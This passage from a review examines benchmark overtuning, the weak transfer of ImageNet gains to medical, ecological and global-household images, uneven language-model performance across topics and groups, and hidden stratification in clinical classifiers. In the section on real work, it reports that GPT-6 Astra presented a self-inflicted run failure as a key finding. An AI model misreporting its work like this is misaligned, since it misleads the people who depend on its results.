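| 1 | 12.0% | 12.5% | 1 | 0.5 points | 0 |
| 2 | 10.0% | 10.8% | 2 | 0.8 points | 0 |
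| 3 | 10.6% | 10.2% | 2 | 0.8 points | 0 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 11.3% | 4 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |

After two configurations, the validation score is already 0.8 points too optimistic, but the search has correctly replaced configuration 1 with a better one. A gap between validation and test scores doesn't harm the choice if it is about the same for every configuration. Overtuning begins when configuration 4 replaces configuration 2, because configuration 4 has a lower validation error but a true error 0.5 points higher. Configuration 3 has the lowest true error, but it never led on validation, so failing to select it doesn't count as overtuning.

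The search was still worthwhile, since configuration 4 beats configuration 1 by 1.2 points. Stopping after configuration 2 would have gained 1.7 points, so overtuning lost 0.5 of those 1.7 points, or about 29%. Schneider and colleagues call this fraction relative overtuning. They call overtuning severe when the fraction exceeds 1, which means the final choice is worse than the starting point.

### How common is overtuning?

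Schneider and colleagues reanalysed random and fixed-grid searches from seven public collections. About 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% severe overtuning. These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning never improved the test score by at least 0.001 (0.1 percentage points of accuracy), because dividing by a tiny improvement makes the relative measure unstable.

The results also varied widely between collections. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the searches and was severe in more than 15%. The pooled figures are therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular project.

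They may also overstate the problem, because the test sets were finite. If two successive leaders are equally good, the later one will do worse on the test set about half the time by luck, and this counts as overtuning. Small improvements can also make overtuning look severe. A search that gains 0.2 points and then loses 0.3 counts as severe, although the final choice is only 0.1 points worse than the first. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* found more reassuring results in its 2026 experiments, where validation and test performance improved together over searches of up to 200 steps.

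To find out what drives overtuning, Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. Each task had two classes and 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. The table converts their regression results into multipliers, so 0.5 means half and 2 means double. The row for Bayesian optimisation comes from a separate comparison of shorter searches.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning when it occurs |
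|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Repeated cross-validation instead of one split | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| AUC instead of accuracy | 2.06 | 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Bayesian optimisation (HEBO) instead of random search | 1.09 | 0.74 |

With 500 examples and a single 80/20 split, the validation set has only 100 examples, so one lucky prediction raises accuracy by a percentage point. Cross-validation reduces this noise by dividing the data into, say, five parts, holding out each part in turn and averaging the scores. Repeated cross-validation does this five times with different divisions, which takes 25 training runs per configuration.

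Overtuning was slightly more common with log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, than with accuracy, but it was less than half as large. The learning algorithm had the biggest effect. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, was far more prone to overtuning than elastic net, a simple linear method. Longer searches also made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off.

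For benchmarks as large as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the main danger is therefore that a valid average score can conceal poor performance on subgroups. Overtuning is also a danger when data are scarce, as they may be for a hospital with a few hundred patients or a developer who selects models by their accuracy on a small subgroup.

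## Do gains on image benchmarks carry over to practical tasks?

Scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are a fair guide to how models will rank on new images of the same kind. But a hospital or an agricultural agency needs to know whether a model that does better on photographs of dogs and trucks will also do better on X-rays or diseased leaves. Large early gains on ImageNet carried over to practical tasks, but later gains often didn't. Some of the gains have also been larger on photos from European homes than on photos from African homes.

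### Two ways a benchmark can mislead

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) draws on 107 survey papers to classify the ways benchmark results mislead. Failures of internal validity are faults in the comparison itself, such as software bugs, mislabelled test data, an overused test set, or a poorly tuned rival method. In 2018, for instance, a collection of training tricks raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by four points and put it ahead of some newer architectures, so part of those architectures' apparent advantage probably came from better training rather than better design.

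Gains on an image benchmark may not carry over to a broader task, such as classifying medical images, if the benchmark doesn't represent that task. This is a failure of external validity, and it can happen even when the comparison on the benchmark is sound. Adaptive overfitting is a failure of internal validity, so the reassuring evidence about it doesn't settle whether gains carry over. Researchers often gather little evidence on that question. Liao and colleagues found that over 65% of the 103 conference papers they sampled tested their methods on three datasets or fewer.

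### Six datasets collected for a purpose

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and trained them further on six datasets collected for practical purposes. For each network and dataset, they tried a grid of 60 hyperparameter configurations and kept the best result, so their findings are unlikely to be due to reusing settings that didn't suit these datasets.

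The table shows four of the networks, with their ImageNet accuracy in brackets and all scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column is the slope of a line fitted to the 14 networks above 70% on ImageNet. A slope of 0.11 means that networks scoring ten points higher on ImageNet scored on average 1.1 points higher on the practical task.

| Task and metric | AlexNet (56.5%) | VGG-16 (73.4%) | ConvNeXt-tiny (82.5%) | EfficientNet B4 (83.4%) | Slope above 70% |
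|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps (accuracy) | 63.6 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 73.5 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease (weighted kappa) | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 0.01 |
| Proteins under a microscope (F1) | 38.5 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma (AUC) | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease (accuracy) | 82.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 0.02 |
| Land use from satellites (accuracy) | 97.9 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 0.00 |

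Moving from AlexNet to VGG-16 improved scores on all six tasks, by 1 to 29 points. Above 70% accuracy on ImageNet, further gains came with little or no improvement on four of the tasks. The exceptions were the camera trap and protein tasks, but even their improvement is uncertain. Their correlations with ImageNet accuracy were 0.17 and 0.26, and with only 14 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

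A newer architecture, ConvNeXt-tiny from 2022, still came first of the 19 networks on three tasks and second on two others. But ImageNet accuracy was a poor way to find it, since EfficientNet B4 scored higher on ImageNet and did worse on all six tasks. DenseNet-121, the 2016 architecture used in CheXNet, was the best network for proteins despite an ImageNet accuracy of only 74.4%.

A flat line can also mean that a task is too easy. That is probably true of the satellite images, where most of the networks scored above 99%, but not of diabetic eye disease. The eye disease task is scored by quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with clinicians' grades and penalises large disagreements most. Fang and colleagues entered several networks in the online competition that the dataset came from. Stronger colour and geometric augmentation raised ResNet-50's best kappa from 0.867 to 0.900,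 so there was room to improve. The slope in the table implies that ten extra points on ImageNet would add only about 0.001 to kappa.

Augmentation that improves accuracy on ImageNet doesn't always improve it on other tasks. Pretraining with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%, but its accuracy on camera-trap images fell from 72.0% to 71.6%. Fine-tuning on these images with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions, raised camera-trap accuracy to 73.6%. For two small vision transformers, extra augmentation made no significant difference.

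When Fang and colleagues repeated their procedure on CIFAR-10, ImageNet accuracy predicted performance well. They suggest that the results differ because the images come from different sources. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of pictures from the web, as do the 12 datasets on which Kornblith and others had earlier found strong transfer. The practical datasets came from cameras in the field, clinics, microscopes and satellites, and their images were less similar to ImageNet's by a standard statistical measure. The number of classes, the size of the training set and the size of the network didn't explain the results.

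The results also depended on the metric. On melanoma, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more clearly ahead in accuracy than in AUC. Only 8.8% of those images are malignant, so a developer who measured transfer by accuracy alone could conclude that a better ImageNet network was much better at detecting cancer when it was only slightly better.

### Do architectures keep their ranking?

Fang and colleagues started from weights learned on ImageNet, so their results mix the effect of an architecture with that of its earlier training. Tuggener and colleagues separated the two by training 500 randomly generated convolutional architectures from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. The table shows the rank correlation between the architectures' performance on ImageNet and on each of the other datasets. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the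 reverse order.

| Dataset | Classes | Rank correlation with ImageNet | Rank correlation with an ImageNet subset of similar class count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetles in a museum collection | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
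| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

For natural scenes and power lines, architectures that did well on ImageNet tended to do worse than average. The ranking for museum beetles was almost the same as for ImageNet, while the ranking for ordinary photographs of scenery was partly reversed, so whether a dataset consists of web images doesn't seem to explain the differences well. The number of classes seems to matter. When Tuggener and colleagues compared each dataset with a cut-down ImageNet that had about as many classes, the average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.51. Keeping all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each had a much smaller effect, so the increase came mostly from reducing the number of classes rather than the amount of data.

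The slightly negative correlation for CIFAR-10 looks inconsistent with the strong positive one that Fang and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the 500 architectures all needed about the same amount of computation, while famous networks vary enormously in size. If larger networks do better on both datasets, that alone produces a correlation. Starting from ImageNet weights brought the rankings closer to ImageNet's on the datasets where those weights lowered errors most, so a developer who reuses them may lose less by choosing an architecture on ImageNet than one who trains from scratch.

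Software that designs networks automatically also depends on gains carrying over, because researchers mostly develop it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *NAS-Bench-360*, Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021) trained all 15,625 architectures from a standard collection on two new tasks, recognising hand gestures from muscle signals and predicting the flow of a fluid. The architectures' rankings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet had agreed closely, but the CIFAR-100 ranking did not correlate with the ranking on either new task. The researchers trained each architecture only once per task, so variation between runs may explain some of the disagreement, but only very large variation could hide a strong relationship.

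Tu and colleagues also compared search methods with a fixed Wide ResNet, a common image network, on ten tasks. A version of DARTS, a popular search method, beat the fixed network by 14.6% overall. It cut the error on fluid flow from 0.073 to 0.026, but its error rate on hand gestures was 17.7%, compared with 6.8% for the fixed network with default settings.

There is some evidence that gains on one image benchmark do carry over to another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes work by Salaudeen and Hardt, who retrained six well-known types of network on ImageNot, a dataset of ImageNet's size with different contents. The networks that had brought improvements on ImageNet brought similar improvements on ImageNot. But both datasets are large collections of web images, so this supports transfer between web datasets and doesn't contradict the results for practical datasets.

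### Newer models and ecology

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested 46 of them on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton and recognising individual beluga whales. The models included CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with captions. Stevens froze each model's weights and trained a simple classifier on its output.

ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the models' average ecology scores. The rank correlation was 0.55 for all the models and 0.42 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.65) for those above 75% on ImageNet. Leaving out the weakest models normally lowers a correlation somewhat.

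Stevens calculates from the correlation of 0.42 that, of two strong models, the one with higher ImageNet accuracy is worse at ecology about 30% of the time. That calculation uses the formula for Kendall's rank correlation, but the study used Spearman's, for which the figure would be about 36% if the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Choosing the model with higher ImageNet accuracy is still better than choosing at random, and among the leading models of each family, SigLIP 2 had both the highest ImageNet accuracy and the highest ecology score.

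### Household objects around the world

The average score on a practical dataset can also hide differences between groups, and most of these studies report only one score per task. Studies that compare regions of the world are an exception. DeVries and colleagues (2019), in *Does object recognition work for everyone?*, found that accuracy could differ by as much as 20% between regions. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, then asked whether progress on ImageNet was closing such gaps.

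Researchers tested 98 models on two collections of photographs. DollarStreet shows objects in homes with a wide range of incomes across more than 50 countries. GeoDE contains pictures that internet users in 19 countries took themselves. For each test set, they fitted a line relating the models' accuracy to their ImageNet accuracy. Each extra point on ImageNet was associated with a gain of 0.53 points on DollarStreet, 1.18 on ImageNet-V2 and an average of 1.44 on three harder benchmarks of sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual settings. They summarise this as accuracy improving about 2.5 times as fast on standard benchmarks as on global data.

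Mismatched labels may explain some of the difference. Most of the models could only predict one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so each DollarStreet category had to be matched to an ImageNet class, and some of the matches are loose. Homes are matched to "manufactured home", for example, and medication to "medicine cabinet". A model could recognise a brick house and still be marked wrong, which limits how much a better model can gain on DollarStreet.

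The gap between regions also grew. Accuracy on DollarStreet's European images rose almost twice as fast as on its African ones, and the difference between them went from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the strongest. Richards and colleagues describe the gap as more than tripling, but that comparison depends heavily on the weakest models, which can't have a large gap because they recognise very little anywhere. ResNets, which were already usable, had an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0. On those figures the gap still grew, but modestly.

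Income explains part of the accuracy gap between European and African images in DollarStreet, because the African homes are poorer on average. Within two middle income brackets, one CLIP model was still 6.6 and 8.7 points more accurate on European images than on African ones. These differences are substantial, but about half the size of the overall gaps.

On GeoDE, the gap didn't widen in step with benchmark progress. It averaged 5.0 points for ResNets and was 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and accuracy improved at similar rates in both regions. GeoDE is easier for ImageNet models because its categories are broad, and one can match dozens of ImageNet classes. All its contributors also had internet access, so their homes may differ less between regions than those in DollarStreet. The gap widened in step with benchmark progress only on DollarStreet, but better models didn't remove it on either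 dataset.

Retraining on more representative images helped a lot. Richards and colleagues took a vision transformer and retrained only its last layer, the part that turns the network's features into labels, on DollarStreet's training images:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| DollarStreet gap between Europe and Africa | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% |
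| GeoDE gap between Europe and Africa | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

Much of the 53-point rise on DollarStreet presumably came from learning that dataset's labels. GeoDE is a better test, because the retraining used none of its images. Average accuracy on GeoDE seems to have improved, but it is less certain that the gap narrowed. An appendix reports the same experiment with nearly identical accuracies but different gaps, 1.8 points on DollarStreet and 4.3 on GeoDE. If the 4.3 figure is right, retraining barely narrowed the gap on GeoDE.

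### Tuning or training data?

These results support one part of the 2021 hypothesis, that benchmarks can be a poor guide to practical tasks, but they don't show that heavy tuning is the reason. The models that Richards and colleagues compared differ in architecture, training data and hyperparameters all at once. Tuggener and colleagues held the data and most of the training recipe fixed on each dataset, but varied the architecture, not the amount of tuning. Fang and colleagues retuned every network for every task and acknowledge that it is unclear whether researchers have over-optimised for ImageNet.

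Training data is a strong rival explanation, with some experimental support. Richards and colleagues trained one network several times on the same number of DollarStreet images, raising the share from Western regions from 50% to 100%. The performance gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled. Many large models are trained on similarly uneven datasets. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) analysed captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses and roads, in three large collections used to train models like Stable Diffusion and Qwen-VL, and found substantial disparities between regions.

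A model's training objective may also matter. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compared two models with different objectives on five prostate MRI tasks. Performance improved more when the original training was better aligned with the new task, but with only two models, other differences between them could explain the result.

A comparison of six ResNet-50 networks comes closest to testing the effect of the training recipe, since most of them differed mainly in data augmentation. Their DollarStreet gaps ranged from 13.5 to 16.2 points and had no clear relation to their ImageNet accuracy. The most accurate network on ImageNet (78.6%) had a gap of 16.1 points, and the least accurate (76.3%) had a gap of 15.2. AugMix narrowed the gap slightly on both DollarStreet and GeoDE. Each recipe was represented by only one network, so some of these differences could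 be due to the random seed. The recipe seems to affect the gap by a few points at most, much less than retraining on DollarStreet did.

### Test collections built from real tasks

If web photographs don't represent practical tasks well, developers could choose models by their performance on a collection of practical tasks instead. Fang and colleagues found some support for this. The tasks they studied had little in common visually, but on every task except the satellite images, a network's average performance on the other practical tasks helped predict its score, even after accounting for its ImageNet accuracy.

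One such collection is WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. In its datasets, the test data differ from the training data as they might in practice, for example because the photographs come from new camera traps or the tissue slides from a different hospital. Another, *BioBench*, covers ecology in more depth. It scores most tasks by macro-F1, the plain average of each class's F1 score, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

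A collection still needs a rule for combining its tasks, and the obvious choice is another average. Fang and colleagues recommend exactly that. The *BioBench* results show the risk. SigLIP 2 has a higher mean score than BioCLIP 2, a model specialised for biology, but their strengths differ greatly:

| Model | Mean of nine tasks | Fungi | Pressed plants | Mammal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 43.5 | 39.0 | 65.2 | 73.9 |
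| BioCLIP 2 | 41.7 | 51.0 | 73.1 | 46.4 |

A mycologist who picked the model with the better mean would lose 12 points on fungi.

The tasks also have to suit the models. On beluga whales, the leading models of each family scored between 1.7 and 9.2, while a system built for that task reached 66.5. Some of this gap may be due to the frozen weights. Stevens notes that testing with frozen weights will underestimate what a model can do after further training, so the rankings may not hold for a developer who plans to train the whole network.

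Collecting images from more places doesn't guarantee good labels either. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) argues that datasets such as DollarStreet and GeoDE often fold culturally important objects into generic categories. A model could then get full marks for calling a specialised cooking vessel a pot, even if it can't tell that vessel from any other pot. Once a dataset becomes popular, researchers will also tune their models to it, as they did with ImageNet. A developer building a model for a particular clinic or forest therefore still needs test images from there.

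## Do language-model benchmarks hide the same failures?

Developers of language models also tend to keep whatever scores best on average, and they have more options. They compare checkpoints, mixtures of training data (how much code, web text or text in each language to include) and ways of further training a text predictor to be an assistant. They choose the prompt that introduces each test question, which can change a score without changing the model, and then choose which variant to release. Any of these choices can harm a subgroup in the same way as a choice of learning rate.

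A subgroup can be a set of questions, such as those on physics, or a group of people, such as speakers of a dialect. Weakness at physics affects everyone who asks about it, but a model that misreads a dialect may fail its speakers on every subject. Most of the evidence that averages hide gaps concerns questions, so it doesn't establish that they also hide gaps between groups of people.

### A measure of evenness

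Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony, which is meant to show how well a model's average represents the different parts of a benchmark. They first sort the questions into between 2 and 20 groups, putting questions together when the model's predicted answers to them are similar. Let $w_i$ be group $i$'s share of the questions, $a_i$ the model's accuracy on it, and $\mu$ the average accuracy. Each group gets a weight that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the average:

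$$p_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j}, \qquad K_i = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

Harmony is the entropy of these weights, which is highest when they are all equal, divided by its maximum for $k$ groups:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

It runs from 0 to 1. $b$ sets what distance from the average counts as far. It is about 1.5 times the median distance between the groups' accuracies and their median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points.

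Because $b$ grows with the differences between groups, Harmony is a poor measure of how large those differences are. The table applies the formula to four invented models with two groups each. A and B are the two configurations from the first section's example, where B was 8 points better on the minority.

| Model | Group shares | Group accuracies | Average | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% and 5% | 96% and 80% | 95.2% | 0.08 |
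| B | 95% and 5% | 95.5% and 88% | 95.1% | 0.08 |
| C | 95% and 5% | 95% and 95% | 95.0% | 0.29 |
| D | 50% and 50% | 100% and 0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |

A and B have the same Harmony. C treats both groups identically but has low Harmony because one group makes up most of the benchmark. D gets every question in one group wrong and still has perfect Harmony, because both groups are equally far from the average. The measure is more informative with more groups, but doubling every group's distance from the average usually wouldn't change it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't designed to measure the size of gaps and recommend it as a supplement to results for each group. It could help a developer decide which benchmarks to examine more closely, but not whether to release A or B.

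### What happens when the mix of questions changes

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. The models came from five families with public weights: Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2. Harmony differed a lot between benchmarks, and it tended to vary more between models on benchmarks where its average was lower (a correlation of −0.79). These results did not depend much on the grouping method. When the researchers used the same groups for every model, based on the similarity of the questions' text, the new values had a correlation of 0.90 with the originals.

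They then removed between 5% and 50% of each benchmark's questions, choosing those most similar to other questions and removing more from benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. It often shifted by a statistically significant amount on those with low Harmony, such as PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Removing more questions tends to shift a score more, but the pattern persisted when the researchers removed the same fraction from every benchmark.

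The experiment shows that the mix of questions can change the average score on benchmarks people use, but not that the rebalanced score is better. If most of a model's users ask about one topic, a benchmark dominated by that topic may describe their experience well.

Across training checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, Harmony dipped early and then rose steadily, while average accuracy changed only slightly. A developer choosing among those checkpoints by average accuracy would have had little reason to prefer the later ones, which performed more evenly by this measure. Larger models performed more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families but less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families, so size doesn't reliably predict evenness.

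Accuracy by topic is easier to interpret. The table compares two Qwen3 models on the 102 college physics questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. The numbers of correct answers were calculated from the percentages Uzunoğlu and colleagues report.

| Topic | Questions | Qwen3-4B correct | Qwen3-14B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical phenomena and applications | 17 | 2 | 10 |
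| Classical physics | 21 | 10 | 13 |
| Quantum mechanics | 23 | 15 | 17 |
| Thermodynamics | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Solid state physics | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Electromagnetism | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Special relativity | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 102 | 60 (58.8%) | 71 (69.6%) |

A single topic accounts for 8 of the 11 questions by which the larger model leads. Uzunoğlu and colleagues emphasise that the smaller model does better on electromagnetism and special relativity, but it leads by only one question and two questions respectively, which could easily be luck.

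A model can also perform evenly across topics and still be inaccurate. On college biology, the smallest Qwen3 model had the highest Harmony of the five tested, at 0.95, because it got about half the questions right in every topic. The largest had a Harmony of 0.86 but got at least 87% right in every topic.

### Rankings by topic on LMArena

LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie, so the ranking depends on what visitors ask about.

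Jung, Lee and colleagues (*Who Defines "Best"?*, 2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes, which covered 53 models between April and July 2025. They used language models and manual corrections to sort the prompts into 53 mid-level topics and 400 narrower ones. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner for 79% of those. Another 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

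For some topics, including home maintenance, the model rankings almost matched the overall ranking, with rank correlations above 0.93. But the correlation was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A company choosing a model for that work by the overall ranking alone would have passed over all three.

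Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. An average mid-level topic has about 2,560 votes, which gives each model roughly 70 wins and losses combined, excluding ties. A win rate based on 70 votes has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, enough for closely matched models to swap places. But noise can't explain everything. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

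The votes are also an imperfect measure of quality. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to 2,143 mathematical questions. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, perhaps because they preferred one style of explanation. Breaking the ranking down by topic doesn't fix this, because each topic's results come from the same votes.

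The researchers' remedy is a tool that lets people choose and weight the topics they care about, then recalculates the ranking. In effect, each user replaces the leaderboard's group shares with their own. Ten people with experience of AI models tried it in 45-minute sessions. One who had considered Claude Opus the best model found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they selected. Another saw a model with a 100% win rate in mathematics education but ignored it because it rested on few votes. Small vote counts will be a common problem with narrow topics, since each of the 400 has, on average, only about nine wins or losses per model. The study shows that people can use the tool to question a ranking, but it didn't test whether they ended up with a model that worked better for them.

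### Private testing of many variants

Leaderboards also influence which variants developers release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that LMArena let a few companies test many variants privately before publishing a result. In the most extreme case reported, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average.

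LMArena replied that it tries to meet every company's testing requests, and that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. That policy stops a company from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but the released model can still be the best of 27 privately tested variants. Fresh votes after the release would correct for luck but not for specialisation, because a variant chosen to please LMArena's voters would keep pleasing them whether or not it was better for anyone else.

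Singh and colleagues also tested specialisation more directly by training a model on more data from LMArena, which raised its win rate on a test resembling the site's prompts by up to 112%. This is unusually good evidence that tuning towards a leaderboard can raise scores on it, but an overall win rate doesn't show which groups gain or lose.

### Similar index scores, different work

Combining many benchmarks into one index doesn't remove the problem. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores from one such index, published by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

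Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. An organisation with similar work that relied on the index would have had no reason to choose Fable over Astra.

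These percentages are themselves averages. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% in an earlier round of tests meant that a model's output met 65% of the criteria for judging an employee's work. They count that as a failure, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. One mistake like that can make a report useless even if it meets most of the other criteria.

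The 17-point gap may not be very precise. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the earlier round had only 11 tasks, so a couple of unusual results could move an average by several points. The gap also doesn't show that anyone overtuned GPT-6.2 Astra to benchmarks. Hong and colleagues list training to the test as one reason why benchmark scores can exceed practical ability, but another is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Two models could tie on those tasks and differ on open-ended work even if neither was tuned to the benchmarks.

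### Differences between groups of people

None of these comparisons measures whether a model serves some people worse than others. Poor performance on a dialect would barely lower a benchmark's average if few questions used that dialect, and wouldn't lower it at all if none did. The 19 benchmarks in the Harmony study are in English, so they can't measure how well a model answers in other languages.

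Developers rarely report in detail how a model's performance differs between groups when they release it. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 release reports and scored how well each one covered seven subjects, including these differences. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to interpret them. For the 47 models released in the first three quarters of 2025, the average score for group differences was about 0.7. Across all the years studied, the average was 2.0 for Cohere, 1.33 for Google, 1.18 for OpenAI, 0.67 for Anthropic and 0 for Ai2.

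Outside researchers' evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail across all seven subjects, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. These scores measure reporting rather than fairness, so a developer with a low score may have a model that works equally well for everyone, or may have tested it and not published the results. But one developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If that is typical, many developers choose a variant without knowing how it performs for different groups.

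The speech recognition study by Ginjala and colleagues measures such a gap in a 2026 experiment, with the highest error rates for Black speakers. But it tested speech transcription, and a chatbot that reads typed questions could have larger or smaller gaps, or gaps between different groups. LMArena's data record the language of each prompt, so they might help compare performance across languages, but win rates by language would show which model people preferred rather than how often each model was right.

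Even a clear gap between languages or dialects wouldn't show that tuning was responsible, because some languages have far less text to train on, and that alone could produce the same gap. No study appears to have varied how heavily a language model was tuned to benchmarks and then compared its accuracy for different groups of people.

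## How can failing groups be found when nobody has labelled them?

A developer can compare accuracy across groups only if someone has recorded which group each example belongs to, and often nobody has. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices approved in the US, which found that patients' race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of them. Some groups also depend on features that nobody would think to record.

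### The chest drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a copy of CheXNet, the classifier in the 50-seed experiment. The copy detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist then labelled whether each test image showed a chest drain, the tube doctors usually insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

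A drain means doctors have already found the collapsed lung and started treating it. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the patients without drains are the ones a detector could help most. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected patients already being treated.

Hidden stratification occurs when a labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model's performance differs. Comparing men with women wouldn't have revealed the gap between drained and undrained cases. Selecting models by overall AUC could also widen that gap. The drained cases together carry four times the weight of the undrained ones, so the search would favour models that are good at spotting drains.

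### Three ways to look

An expert can list finer classes in advance and label the test images with them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so it missed about four, but those were about a third of its 12 misses. However, experts can only list the groups they think of, labelling is slow, and new treatments or diseases can make a list out of date.

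Alternatively, an expert can go through a model's mistakes and look for patterns. The radiologist discovered the drain problem this way, by noticing that many missed cases had no drain. This takes less labelling, but it relies on someone spotting the pattern. A rare group may produce too few errors for a pattern to show, even if the model fails on most of its members.

The third method is clustering. Before making a prediction, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its features. Images with similar features may have something in common that the labels don't record. The researchers used k-means, a simple clustering algorithm:

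1. Take the features of every test image in one class, such as pneumothorax.
2. Divide the images into *k* clusters. K-means places *k* centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats.
3. Among clusters of more than 100 images, pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Do this for *k* = 2, 3, 4 and 5, and keep the pair whose centres are furthest apart.

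They then checked whether the two clusters contained different shares of the groups they already knew about:

| Hidden group | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 17% | 84% |
| Abnormal bone X-ray with metal hardware | 29% | 26% |
| Abnormal bone X-ray with degenerative joint disease | 12% | 8% |

Clustering largely separated the drained cases from the undrained ones. It barely separated the groups of bone X-rays, although the model performed much better on hardware (AUC 0.98) than on joint disease (AUC 0.76). Even when clustering works, someone has to look at the clusters and work out what the images in each one have in common.

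### Training on estimated groups

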